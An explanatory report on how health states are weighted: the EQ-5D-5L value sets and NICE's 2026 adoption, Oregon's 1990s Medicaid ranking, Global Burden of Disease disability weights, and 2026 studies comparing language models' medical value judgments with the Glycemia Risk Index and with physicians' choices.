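Three levels are too coarse to detect many improvements, so the EuroQol Group, the non-profit network that owns the questionnaire, introduced a version with five levels: no, slight, moderate, severe and extreme problems. The new version describes 3,125 states and needed its own weights.

Devlin and colleagues interviewed 996 people in England in 2012 and 2013. Each answered ten time trade-off questions and made seven discrete choices. The researchers removed 84 people who gave every state the same value or rated the worst state no lower than the mildest one they saw. They fitted one model to both kinds of answer. The model has 20 losses, four for each dimension, and no extra penalty for extreme problems.

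Analysed separately, the time trade-offs and the discrete choices didn't fully agree even on the order of the dimensions. Usual activities had more weight than self-care in the time trade-offs, but less in the discrete choices. Pain and anxiety or depression had the most weight in both.

The closest match to state 11223 in the new questionnaire has moderate problems with usual activities, moderate pain and extreme anxiety. Subtracting the losses for these problems (0.063, 0.084 and 0.289) from 1 gives a weight of 0.564, more than twice Dolan's 0.255. The table shows how this difference affects the value of treatment.

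| Benefit to a patient in this state | QALYs, Dolan (1997) | QALYs, Devlin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One year in full health instead | 0.745 | 0.436 |
| One extra year of life in the same state | 0.255 | 0.564 |

Higher weights for illness make life-extending treatments look better and treatments that only relieve symptoms look worse. Billions of pounds could therefore depend on a survey of fewer than a thousand people. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. The Department of Health commissioned an independent review before NICE decided whether to use the survey results.

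In their review, *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020) found that 47% of participants had valued more than a fifth of the states inconsistently, for example by valuing a state no higher than a plainly worse one. By their estimate, this was double the rate in the older survey. Over half the participants said it was hard to decide when two lives were equally good. The reviewers also judged that the statistical model's parameters could not be uniquely determined, that its estimates had not converged, and that it overvalued mild states.

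Van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020) replied in *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England* that many of these answers were not mistakes. Someone who wouldn't give up any life to avoid slight trouble walking gives that state the same value as full health, and may mean it. They also objected that the reviewers had compared their participants with those left in the older survey after its researchers had removed some of the worst data. Among everyone interviewed, 57% in the newer survey and 75% in the older one gave at least one inconsistent answer.

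This weakens the claim that the new data were worse than the old. People in the older survey valued twelve states instead of ten, which gave them more chances to be inconsistent, but that difference seems too small to reverse the result. This doesn't show that the new data were good, however. Devlin and colleagues had themselves noticed that the share of states rated worse than dead varied with the interviewer, which is hard to explain by respondents' genuine preferences.

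The two sides also disagreed about whether the time trade-offs covered enough health states. They covered 86, under 3% of the total. Van Hout and colleagues replied that a well-chosen set of states can be enough to estimate every loss in the model, whatever the percentage. Fiebig, an econometrician whom NICE asked for advice, agreed, provided that a state's total loss is the sum of its individual losses.

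Fiebig doubted that losses on separate dimensions of health simply add up. Studies in Australia had found that a health state's value falls sharply when the first dimension reaches its worst level and falls less when others do too, the pattern Dolan's penalty describes. Devlin and colleagues had tested for such interactions, but Fiebig thought their survey covered too few states to detect them. Part of the gap between 0.255 and 0.564 may therefore come from the choice of formula rather than a change in what people want.

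The elaborate statistical model made less difference than the dispute suggested. Fiebig compared the published weights with those from a simpler model of the same answers. For four of the five health states he checked, the weights differed by no more than 0.006. The gap was larger only for the worst state, at −0.284 against −0.235. He found no proof that the flaws in the data had biased the weights substantially, but he still advised NICE not to use them and to collect new data, partly to restore trust. The EuroQol Group, whose product he was recommending against, had paid for his advice through an unrestricted grant.

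Brouwer also advised a new survey, but stressed that its weights might turn out much the same. The EuroQol Group's later quality rules would have excluded much of the English data. He also drew attention to how the work was governed. Devlin's team had wanted to publish several alternative models, but a steering group that included officials from NICE and the Department of Health told them to publish only one, so that companies couldn't pick whichever favoured their product. Fixing one model in advance does prevent that, but withholding the alternatives made it harder to see how much the choice of model mattered.

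NICE did not adopt the English weights. It told companies to convert answers from the new questionnaire to the old one and to keep using Dolan's weights. Van Hout and colleagues complained that this favoured a value set that was more than 20 years old and based on a less sensitive questionnaire. They had a point, since nobody had put Dolan's weights through the same review.

### What NICE decided in 2026

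The replacement survey covered the whole United Kingdom. Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, report 1,200 interviews, 92% of them by video, in which people valued 102 health states by time trade-off. The researchers did not use discrete choice tasks. They let participants flag answers they would reconsider, excluded those answers, and chose between statistical models by criteria they had set in advance. A separate team checked the data at planned points during the study.

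The worst state's weight is −0.567, close to Dolan's −0.594 and far below the −0.285 in the rejected English set. But the average over all states is 0.322, compared with 0.137 in Dolan's set. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from OHE, a health economics research organisation in London, reports that anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for relatively less. Pain still counts most. The paper warns that changes in the questionnaire and interview method may explain part of this, so the comparison doesn't only measure how British values have changed in 30 years.

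Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new weights. The figures are medians.

| Type of treatment | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | +14% | −12% |
| Other medicines that don't extend life | −37% | +59% |

Results for other medicines that do extend life were mixed. The medicines that lost most treat conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and eczema.

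The new weights can also reverse which of two health states counts as better. Biz and colleagues matched each of Dolan's 243 states with its nearest equivalent in the new questionnaire and found many pairs where this happened. A treatment that moved a patient between two such states would gain QALYs under one set of weights and lose them under the other.

In April, NICE (2026) proposed adopting the new weights. It acknowledged that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but expected little effect on its recommendations, because most of the medicines in the hardest-hit group provide few QALYs and a small price cut would offset the change. NICE adopted the weights on 27 August, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry. The association had reviewed 71 decisions,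 found the same pattern, and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. Its members sell those medicines, but its figures agree with those NICE commissioned.

NICE (2025) had also announced in December that its standard limit per QALY would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. A cancer medicine benefits from both the new weights and the higher limit. A migraine medicine that cost £25,000 per QALY under the old weights would cost about £39,700 under the new ones if it followed the median change, which is still above the new limit.

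NICE will not reopen old decisions solely because the weights have changed. Two similar medicines may therefore receive different decisions because one company applied earlier.

### Oregon's list

NICE applies QALYs to one treatment at a time and lets a committee weigh other considerations. In 1990, the American state of Oregon tried to rank almost everything by formula. It wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A commission estimated how much each treatment improved a patient's health, how long the improvement lasted and what it cost. It then ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by

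cost / (improvement in health × years of benefit)

The health weights came largely from a telephone survey in which about 1,000 Oregonians rated states of health on a scale from 0 to 100. The physician David Hadorn published these examples from the draft list in 1991.

| Treatment | Improvement | Years | Cost | Cost per unit of benefit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | $117.60 | 371 |
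| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $117.80 | 372 |
| Splints for jaw pain | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | $122.20 | 376 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $122.50 | 377 |

The commissioners' first list ranked capping a tooth above treating appendicitis or an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb. Both conditions can kill, and few people would put the tooth first. The commissioners withdrew the list, sorted treatments into 17 broad categories with life-saving ones near the top, and then moved individual items by hand where the order still seemed wrong. They published the new list in 1991.

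Bad data caused some of the trouble, because the commission had to estimate costs and benefits for hundreds of treatments quickly, and a small error could move a treatment many places in the ranking. But better data would have helped with these four only by luck. A cap really is cheap, and a formula that divides by cost will always rank some cheap, minor treatments above some expensive, life-saving ones.

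The economist Erik Nord also criticized the health weights. He argued that ratings on a scale indicate little about how much people would sacrifice, which is the weakness of the visual analogue scale. If Oregonians had valued a capped tooth at 0.02 instead of 0.08 when asked to trade years or risks, its cost per unit of benefit would have risen to about $476, putting it far below appendix surgery in priority. On this reading, the formula was sound but the commission used the wrong numbers.

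Hadorn thought the formula left out a value he called the *rule of rescue*, people's strong sense of duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. One operation for ectopic pregnancy costs as much as capping about 105 teeth. By Oregon's figures, the operation produces 34 years' worth of full health, and so do the 105 caps combined, so the formula ranks them equally. Someone who accepts the rule of rescue would save the woman however many teeth the money could cap.

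Fanshel and Bush's person trade-off could have helped distinguish these readings. Respondents would have said how many capped teeth equal one saved life. If they had answered 1,000, new weights could have fixed the list. If most had said that no number was enough, no weights would have worked, because enough small benefits always add up to more than a large one. The commissioners' categories suggest that they held something like the second view, though they may just have distrusted the numbers.

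### The public or the patients

In 1992, the federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan, partly because the survey had relied on what people without disabilities thought about living with a disability. The government feared that such weights would discriminate against disabled patients. The same objection applies to any value set built from the public's answers.

Devlin and colleagues give the usual reason for asking the public, which is that they pay for the health service as taxpayers and may need it as patients. People who don't yet know which illness they will have also have less reason to exaggerate how bad one is. Patients who knew how the health service would use their answers could gain by describing their own disease as terrible.

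Most members of the public have to imagine the health states they rate. When rating blindness, for example, they may think about the shock of losing their sight rather than an ordinary day ten years later. In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients rated life on dialysis more highly than the public did, and later studies have found similar gaps for other conditions. According to this argument, the public's weights reflect mistaken beliefs about what the states are like.

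Defenders of public values reply that patients' answers can mislead too. Some patients learn new skills and build good lives, but others may report contentment because they have stopped hoping for anything better. A health service that relied on those reports would see little reason to treat them. Researchers could partly answer both objections by telling the public how patients describe their lives before asking the questions.

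Using patients' higher values for a disability, instead of the public's, strengthens the case for extending their lives but weakens the case for a cure. Suppose that the public gives a disability a weight of 0.4 and people who have it give it 0.6. Switching to the patients' weight raises the value of an extra year of their lives from 0.4 to 0.6 QALYs, but lowers the value of a cure from 0.6 to 0.4 QALYs a year.

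The two groups also overlap, since a third of the people Devlin and colleagues interviewed had been seriously ill themselves. Experience doesn't always change people's answers, and it made no significant difference among the heart patients surveyed in Kansas City.

The taxpayer argument supports asking the public what the health service should do for everyone, but the time trade-off asks what each person would want for themselves. According to OHE, when researchers ask about end-of-life care from society's point of view, many people would put better quality of life ahead of longer life. The new UK weights, which are built from personal choices, push NICE's calculations towards longer life.

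## Disability weights: from health professionals to the public

Researchers use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) to measure how much harm diseases do to whole populations. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, whereas one QALY is one year of healthy life gained. As the guide *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains, the total for a disease has two parts: the years people lose by dying early, and the years they live with the disease multiplied by a *disability weight*. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies 30 years early loses 10 × 0.2 + 30 = 32 DALYs.

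The best-known totals come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares how much health people lose to hundreds of diseases and injuries. Its researchers based their first large set of weights, published in 1996, on the judgments of a few health professionals. In 2012, they replaced it with weights based on the judgments of about 30,000 members of the public, and the weights for some conditions changed a lot.

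### Ten experts and two questions

The ten health experts on the 1996 panel valued 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Üstün, Rehm and colleagues (1999) explain that the researchers chose professionals because professionals know many conditions and their outcomes. *Disability Weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the panel met in Geneva and discussed 22 "indicator" conditions until its members agreed on a weight for each. They then placed the remaining conditions by comparing them with those 22. Angina got a weight of 0.223, major depression 0.619 and quadriplegia 0.895.

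Nine other groups of experts repeated the exercise, and their average weights correlated well with those from Geneva. The result therefore didn't depend much on which ten experts attended, though it could still depend on the questions they were asked.

Those questions were person trade-offs, which compare groups of different sizes. Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen (2008), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Person Trade-Off*, trace the technique to a 1973 paper that called it "equivalence of numbers". The economist Erik Nord, who criticized Oregon's health weights, named it the person trade-off in 1992. The Geneva panel answered two versions for each indicator condition. For blindness, the two questions would be roughly as follows.

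- *Life extension:* how many blind people would have to gain a year of life to match a year of life for 1,000 healthy people?
- *Cure:* how many blind people would have to gain a year of sight to match a year of life for 1,000 healthy people?

A panellist who answers 2,500 to the life-extension question is treating a year of a blind person's life as worth 1,000 / 2,500, or 0.4, of a healthy year. The disability weight is the remaining 0.6. In the cure question, the weight is 1,000 divided by the answer, so an answer of about 1,667 gives the same 0.6. If the two weights differed, the panellist had to revise the answers until the weights matched.

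### The objection from equal lives

A panellist who believes that a blind person's life is as worth extending as anyone else's would answer 1,000 to the life-extension question, which implies a weight of 0, as if blindness were no loss. The same panellist may think that a year of sight for 5,000 blind people matches a year of life for 1,000 healthy people, which implies a weight of 0.2. Many people would find these answers compatible, but the 1996 rules did not allow both. To keep the first answer, the panellist would have to say that no number of cures could match the year of life for 1,000 healthy people.

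Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, objected that the rule forced people to violate their ethical beliefs and devalue the lives of disabled people. Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, who coordinated a European project on disability weights, replied that the weights express how severe a condition is, not how much a disabled person's life is worth. They argued that if disability didn't count as a loss, preventing or curing it would bring no benefit, which would be the real discrimination against disabled people. But they accepted that the two questions need not give the same value.

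Arnesen and Nord answered that they were criticizing the questions, not the intentions behind DALYs. But they also quoted a 1997 defence of the method, which reported that people "prefer, after appropriate deliberation, to extend the life of healthy individuals". They added that the method's developers had themselves proposed a new approach by 1999.

Essink-Bot's reply is a good defence of having disability weights, since a cure for blindness is valuable only if blindness is a loss. It doesn't justify the rule that made panellists reconcile their answers. It also applies only when the weights are used to measure the burden of disease. If a health service uses a weight of 0.6 for blindness to choose between life-saving treatments, it counts an extra year for a blind person as 0.4 of a year, regardless of what the panel intended.

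Later evidence from Denmark suggests that person trade-offs do mix severity with fairness. Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen interviewed 580 adults about states from the EQ-5D questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 100, the respondents put the worst state, with extreme problems on all five dimensions, at about 5 and immediate death at about 15. Yet their person trade-offs gave that state a value of around 0.6 on the QALY scale, whereas Dolan's weight for it, based on time trade-offs, is negative. They tended to share resources equally between groups of patients, which would raise the values of bad states, though Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen think the structure of their study also contributed. Most states also got significantly different values when the question was about preventing illness instead of treating it.

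### Which of two people is healthier

The replacement weights come from asking respondents a much simpler question, which of two briefly described people was healthier. For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) interviewed 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and surveyed another 16,328 people from 167 countries online. Education varied widely, from Bangladesh, where 43% of respondents had no schooling, to the online survey, where 93% had higher education.

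The descriptions used everyday words for symptoms and for what the person could or couldn't do, and mostly avoided naming the cause. The household surveys covered the 108 of the 220 states that interviewers could describe in 35 words or fewer and present as lasting for life. Each respondent in those surveys compared 15 random pairs.

As in the discrete choice experiments behind some QALY weights, the researchers inferred *how much* healthier one person was from how often respondents disagreed. They used a probit model:

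share who judge A healthier than B = Φ(h_A − h_B)

Here h is a state's position on a scale of healthiness, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the positions of A and B into the share of respondents who choose A. If respondents split evenly, A and B are at the same position. If 69% choose A, it is half a unit healthier than B, and if 84% choose A, it is one unit healthier. The researchers estimated the positions of all 220 states together from 379,492 answers.

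The model assumes that people disagree more when two states are closer. This is usually reasonable, but almost everyone would say that a person with asthma is healthier than a person with equally bad asthma and a missing toe. The model would estimate a large gap from this near-unanimity, although a missing toe makes little difference. Comparing each state with many others reduces the problem, because most pairs involve unlike conditions.

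To relate the healthiness scale to death, the researchers needed a second kind of question. In one version of the online survey, they asked respondents to compare the benefits of programmes that saved lives with those of programmes that prevented a disease. This is again a person trade-off, but it doesn't require anyone to say whether a disabled person's life is less worth extending than a healthy person's. The answers gave rough weights for 30 states. In simple form, the researchers used them to find a and b in

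ln[w / (1 − w)] = a − b × h

where w is the disability weight. Suppose the trade-offs give a weight of 0.05 to a mild state at h = 1 and 0.50 to a severe one at h = −1. Then a is about −1.47 and b about 1.47, and a state halfway between them, at h = 0, gets a weight of 0.19. A straight line would have given it 0.275. Salomon and colleagues chose the curve because earlier evidence suggested that disability weights follow this kind of distribution, so the shape of the scale is partly an assumption and not something respondents said.

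The curve also never goes above 1, so no state can be worse than death, as some are in Dolan's value set for QALYs.

### What moved, and why

The table compares three of the new weights with the older ones, as listed in the World Health Organization's update for 2004. The last two columns show how many years with the condition count as much as one year of life lost under each weight.

| Condition | Old weight | New weight | Years equal to one lost year, old | Years equal to one lost year, new |
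|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.011 | 5.6 | 91 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.420 | 6.7 | 2.4 |

The old and new weights had a correlation of 0.70 across 126 roughly comparable conditions. Many mild conditions got much lower weights. The weight for blindness went from four times the weight for untreated epilepsy to less than half of it.

The researchers changed the judges, the question, the descriptions and the statistics at the same time, so the fall in the weight for blindness doesn't show that the public cares less about blindness than doctors do. Salomon and colleagues suggest that the new question may explain part of the fall, because a blind person can be in good health. Infertility is an even clearer case, because someone who can't have children may be perfectly healthy but very unhappy about it, and asking who is healthier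 doesn't measure that unhappiness.

Some evidence suggests that who the judges were mattered less than what they were asked. *Cross-national agreement on disability weights* (Schwarzinger et al., 2003) compared panels of health professionals and of other graduates in five European countries, using identical person trade-off questions. Answers for quadriplegia differed between countries but not significantly between professionals and the other graduates. This finding covers only one condition, and graduates are not the general public, but it doesn't suggest that medical training changes people's answers much.

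### Rewording a description

Critics soon noticed odd weights in the new set. Complete hearing loss had a weight of only 0.033, less than a tension headache at 0.040. For *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (2015), Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues surveyed another 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They also revised 30 of the descriptions, some of which had left out important consequences of a condition.

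| State | What the new description added | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | trouble communicating with and relating to other people | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | incontinence | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, treated | incontinence | 0.369 | 0.589 |

Adding a few words to the description of complete hearing loss raised its disability weight more than sixfold. In the 2012 set, the weight for blindness was about six times the weight for complete hearing loss, but in the revised set blindness has the slightly lower weight of the two (0.187).

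Adding the European respondents can't explain shifts of this size. The sample doubled, but among the 185 states whose descriptions stayed the same, 57% of the weights changed by less than 0.01, and the largest change was 0.13. The description of a condition seems to affect its weight much more than the respondents' country does.

Experts therefore kept considerable influence after the public took over as judges. Specialists helped write the descriptions, and mentioning or omitting a symptom could change a weight several-fold. The new description of deafness also mixes health with wellbeing, which the researchers wanted to keep separate, because how hard a deaf person finds it to relate to others depends partly on whether those others can sign.

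Labels can have a similar effect. The descriptions of drug dependence named the drug use, whereas other descriptions avoided giving a cause. Heroin dependence got a weight of 0.641 in 2012, higher than the final phase of a terminal illness (about 0.51). Salomon and colleagues suspect that some respondents were expressing disapproval, or imagining other illnesses that drug users often have. In the revision, the weight rose to 0.697 for moderate to severe cases, and the problem remains.

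### Agreement on order, not on death

Salomon and colleagues consider the agreement between countries their most important finding. Earlier, Üstün and colleagues had asked 241 informants in 14 countries to rank conditions, and found differences large enough that they questioned whether one set of weights could serve everywhere. In Salomon and colleagues' 2012 study, the positions of the health states in each survey had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These correlations are slightly inflated because the pooled results include each survey. But the results from the highly educated online sample and the Tanzanian sample, which had the least schooling, also had a correlation of 0.89 with each other.

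Nord objected that the researchers had overstated the agreement and that "health" had no clear meaning as a single quantity. The forum post *Disability Weights* illustrates the first objection. If people in Indonesia thought the worst disabilities were 10% as bad as death and people in Peru thought they were 90% as bad, the two countries' results could still correlate perfectly. The post underrates the data a little by treating them as only a ranking, since the probit model also estimates the gaps between states. But it is right that a high correlation doesn't show that countries agree on how bad these states are compared with death. If one country weights three conditions at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 and another weights them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation is 1, but preventing 20 years of the middle condition is worth one year of life in the first country and ten in the second.

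Salomon and colleagues acknowledged that they had put the life-saving questions only to online respondents, so they could not say whether people in different countries make the same trade-offs between death and disability. The European surveys also included these questions, but many respondents seem to have answered at random, and their answers hardly varied with how severe the condition was or how many people it affected. The 2015 revision therefore reused the 2010 online answers to set the scale. As a result, a small, self-selected group, most of them probably university-educated, determined how all the conditions compare with death, although more than 60,000 people helped to place the conditions relative to one another.

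Agreement may also have been higher because the question was narrower. Salomon and colleagues expected people to agree more about health than about wellbeing, because the effect of an illness on someone's life depends on things like insurance and family support. A commenter on the forum post, who had been involved in the 2010 work, thought the change made the weights worse for setting priorities. The commenter wrote that people don't rate someone with infertility or an intellectual disability as much less healthy, but do agree that such conditions make life quite a bit worse. The effect on people's lives seems more relevant to a health ministry deciding whether to fund fertility treatment.

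### The weights in use

The Global Burden of Disease study has kept the public's weights. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* says the 2015 round used them for 235 health states, and *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reported at the end of 2020 that the latest rounds still used them. It also found that researchers use this set more than any other. The World Health Organization has departed from it in places, and the methods document for its Global Health Estimates for 2000 to 2011 has a section on revised weights.

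Some researchers have collected local weights instead. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, used paired comparisons in a poor part of Cape Town because it wasn't clear that the worldwide weights reflected preferences there. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, surveyed 37,318 people about 231 health states. Paired comparisons can show whether people in one place rank conditions differently, but setting a country's own disability weights relative to death also requires questions about death.

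## Comparing language models with the Glycemia Risk Index and with physicians' choices

Many people now ask chatbots for medical advice. Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Researchers can ask these models the same kinds of questions that produced the Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) and the disability weights, then compare the answers with people's. In 2026, one study compared five models' rankings of glucose profiles with the GRI. Another compared twelve models' advice in medical dilemmas with the choices of 25 physicians.

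### Ranking glucose profiles

A model can analyze glucose data accurately and still weigh the risks oddly. In *A case study on using a large language model*, GPT-4 calculated nine of ten standard measures correctly in all ten cases, and two clinicians rated its written summaries highly for accuracy and safety. Neither result shows whether the model would rate a patient with frequent lows as worse off than one with frequent highs.

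Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, invented profiles of people with type 1 diabetes on three kinds of insulin therapy. They showed five commercial models the summary statistics of two profiles at a time and asked them to compare how well the two people's glucose was controlled. They used each model's choices to calculate a percentile for every profile, then compared these percentiles with the GRI and with time in range (TIR).

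Choosing the worse of two profiles is easier than scoring one, and researchers don't have to interpret a model's score of 70 out of 100. The simplest way to turn these choices into a percentile is to count how often the model judged a profile to be the worse one. The result ranks the profiles but, like the GRI's own percentiles, doesn't measure how harmful each one is.

For all three therapies, the newer models' rankings correlated more strongly with the GRI than the older models' did. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models are moving towards the experts' consensus. Alternatively, the newer models' training data may have included the GRI formula, which has been public since 2022. But a model that simply applied the formula would always agree with it, and in a perturbation analysis the models sometimes weighted mild lows and mild highs differently from the GRI.

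### How a high correlation hides a different weight

The following two profiles are invented. The last row halves the GRI's weight on time between 54 and 69 mg/dL, from 2.4 to 1.2.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1% | 0% |
| Low | 6% | 1% |
| High | 20% | 25% |
| Very high | 5% | 10% |
| TIR | 68% | 64% |
| GRI | 41.4 | 38.4 |
| GRI with the weight on "low" halved | 34.2 | 37.2 |

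A is worse off by the GRI, but B is worse off with the lower weight on mild lows. The order flips at any weight below 1.8, so a grader could reverse it by weighting this one item just over a quarter less than the GRI does. A grader who looked only at TIR would also consider B worse off.

This difference almost disappears across a whole set of profiles. Suppose that time in mild lows varies between patients with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and that the rest of the GRI varies independently with a standard deviation of 24 points. A grader that halved the weight on mild lows would correlate at 0.99 with the GRI. One that ignored mild lows would still correlate at 0.97, which is higher than the correlation of 0.95 between the GRI and the clinicians' rankings. Most of the variation between patients comes from highs, so a grader that weights highs correctly will correlate strongly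 with the GRI almost regardless of how it weights lows.

A perturbation test makes a small change to a case and checks whether the grader responds as the reference predicts. For example, a researcher could make two altered copies of one profile. The first spends 3 percentage points more time in mild lows, which adds 7.2 to its GRI. The second spends extra time in mild highs, which the researcher increases until the grader calls the second copy worse. A grader with the GRI's weights switches at 9 percentage points. One that switches at 5 is treating an hour of mild lows as equivalent to 1 hour 40 minutes of mild highs, compared with three hours under the GRI.

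A disagreement found this way isn't necessarily the model's mistake. The GRI's weights on lows have weaker support than its weights on highs, and on the older GRADE curve mild highs are the more dangerous. The difference between A and B is also small. Given the GRI's typical errors, clinicians would rank two profiles 3 points apart in the opposite order about two times in five. One flipped pair is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but a model that flips many pairs in the same direction weights the risks differently from the index.

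### Fifty dilemmas

The GRI covers one disease and measures one kind of trade-off. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test called ValuePrism, with 50 short cases from areas such as intensive care, psychiatry and transplantation. Each case has two recommendations that a reasonable doctor could make. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and the parents want treatment to continue. The doctor must either keep the baby on the ventilator or switch to comfort care that day.

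The cases use four values from a standard framework in medical ethics, which doesn't rank them. *Autonomy* means respecting the patient's wishes, *beneficence* means doing the patient good, *nonmaleficence* means avoiding harm, and *justice* means treating people fairly, including in the use of scarce resources. Tags record whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards each value. Every case must involve at least two values, and neither option can be better on all of them.

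GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and tags from published patient histories. Physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts and rejected 60, often because the answer depended on medical evidence rather than values. They edited 24 of the 50 remaining cases.

Twenty-five American physicians chose one option in each case without seeing the tags. They disagreed a great deal, with a kappa of 0.244. If the two options were about equally popular overall, this kappa means two randomly chosen physicians would agree on roughly 62% of cases. In the median case, the panel split about 18 to 7.

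The twelve models answered each case ten times in January 2026, at a setting that lets answers vary. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about four-fifths of the cases, and it was no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because it sets one model's repeated answers against those of 25 different people. Each physician answered only once, so nobody knows how often a physician would repeat the same choice. Consistency is not a fault in itself, but Chandak and colleagues worry about its effect at scale. If a thousand patients facing the median dilemma each consulted a different doctor, about 280 would hear the minority view, whereas if they all consulted one model, probably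 either none or all of them would.

### From choices to value weights

To estimate what lay behind the choices, Chandak and colleagues used a form of policy capturing. They scored each tag as +1 (promotes), 0 (neutral) or −1 (violates). For each value they subtracted the second option's score from the first's, which gives a difference Δ between −2 and 2. They then fitted

ln[p / (1 − p)] = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

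where p is the share of answers that favour the first option and the four w's are the weights on autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Suppose that the first option promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, while the second does the reverse. With weights of 0.8 on autonomy and 0.5 on nonmaleficence, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the first option should get about 65% of the answers.

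A last step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a value = exp(w / 0.262) / (sum of the same expression over all four values)

Chandak and colleagues chose the constant 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The table gives some of the resulting profiles. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common. The bottom row is calculated from the published physician profile.

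| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 physicians together | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22% | 33% | 21% | 24% | 0.043 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% | 0.176 |
| Four equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.043 |

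The shares exaggerate differences in behaviour. The physicians' share for autonomy is seven times GPT-5.2's, but the fitted weights predict a smaller difference in how often they would choose it. In a dilemma that set only autonomy against beneficence, 56% of the physicians' answers would favour autonomy, compared with 22% of GPT-5.2's. That gap is still large, and these percentages are easier to interpret than the shares.

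Converting weights to shares also discards information. Someone who tossed a coin for every case would get four weights of about zero, and therefore four equal shares. That profile is as close to the physicians' as Mistral Large's and closer than those of ten of the twelve models. It is also closer than the typical physician's, since the median distance between a physician's profile and a profile of the other physicians was 0.053. A small distance therefore doesn't show that a model would give the same advice as a doctor. Anyone who uses this measure should also report how often the model and the doctors chose the same option.

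On that simpler measure, the models agreed with one another more than with physicians. Pairs of models agreed on 60% to 92% of cases, pairs of physicians on 38% to 82%, and model-physician pairs on 28% to 76%. Part of the difference is noise, because each model's answer is the majority of ten responses and each physician's is a single response.

### The edge of the physicians' range

Physicians differ, so some distance from their combined profile is normal. Chandak and colleagues measured how far individual physicians were from a profile of other physicians, and called a model an outlier if its distance exceeded 95% of those distances, a threshold of 0.147. The four outliers were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which each gave autonomy between 6% and 13%.

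The other eight models were within the range, but a single distance can hide an extreme position on one value. Six of the twelve models gave autonomy less than 17%, the lowest share any physician gave it. Claude Opus 4.5 was within the range even though it gave nonmaleficence 53%, well above the highest physician's 38%.

The range of physicians' views may also be too wide. Fifty yes-or-no answers are not many for estimating four weights, so a physician can look unusual by chance, which makes the spread between physicians seem larger than it is. A second analysis reduced this problem by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average. It found the same four outliers and gave four more models, including Claude Opus 4.5, at least an 88% probability of being outside the range. The finding that most models fall within the range therefore depends on the method.

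Profiles also change between versions of a model. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. Its share for autonomy was 12%, twice GPT-5.2's, and its distance from the physicians was 0.141, just inside the threshold. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. OpenAI, which makes both models, partly funded the research, though GPT-5.2 was the furthest of the twelve models from the physicians.

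### Who decides what a choice stands for

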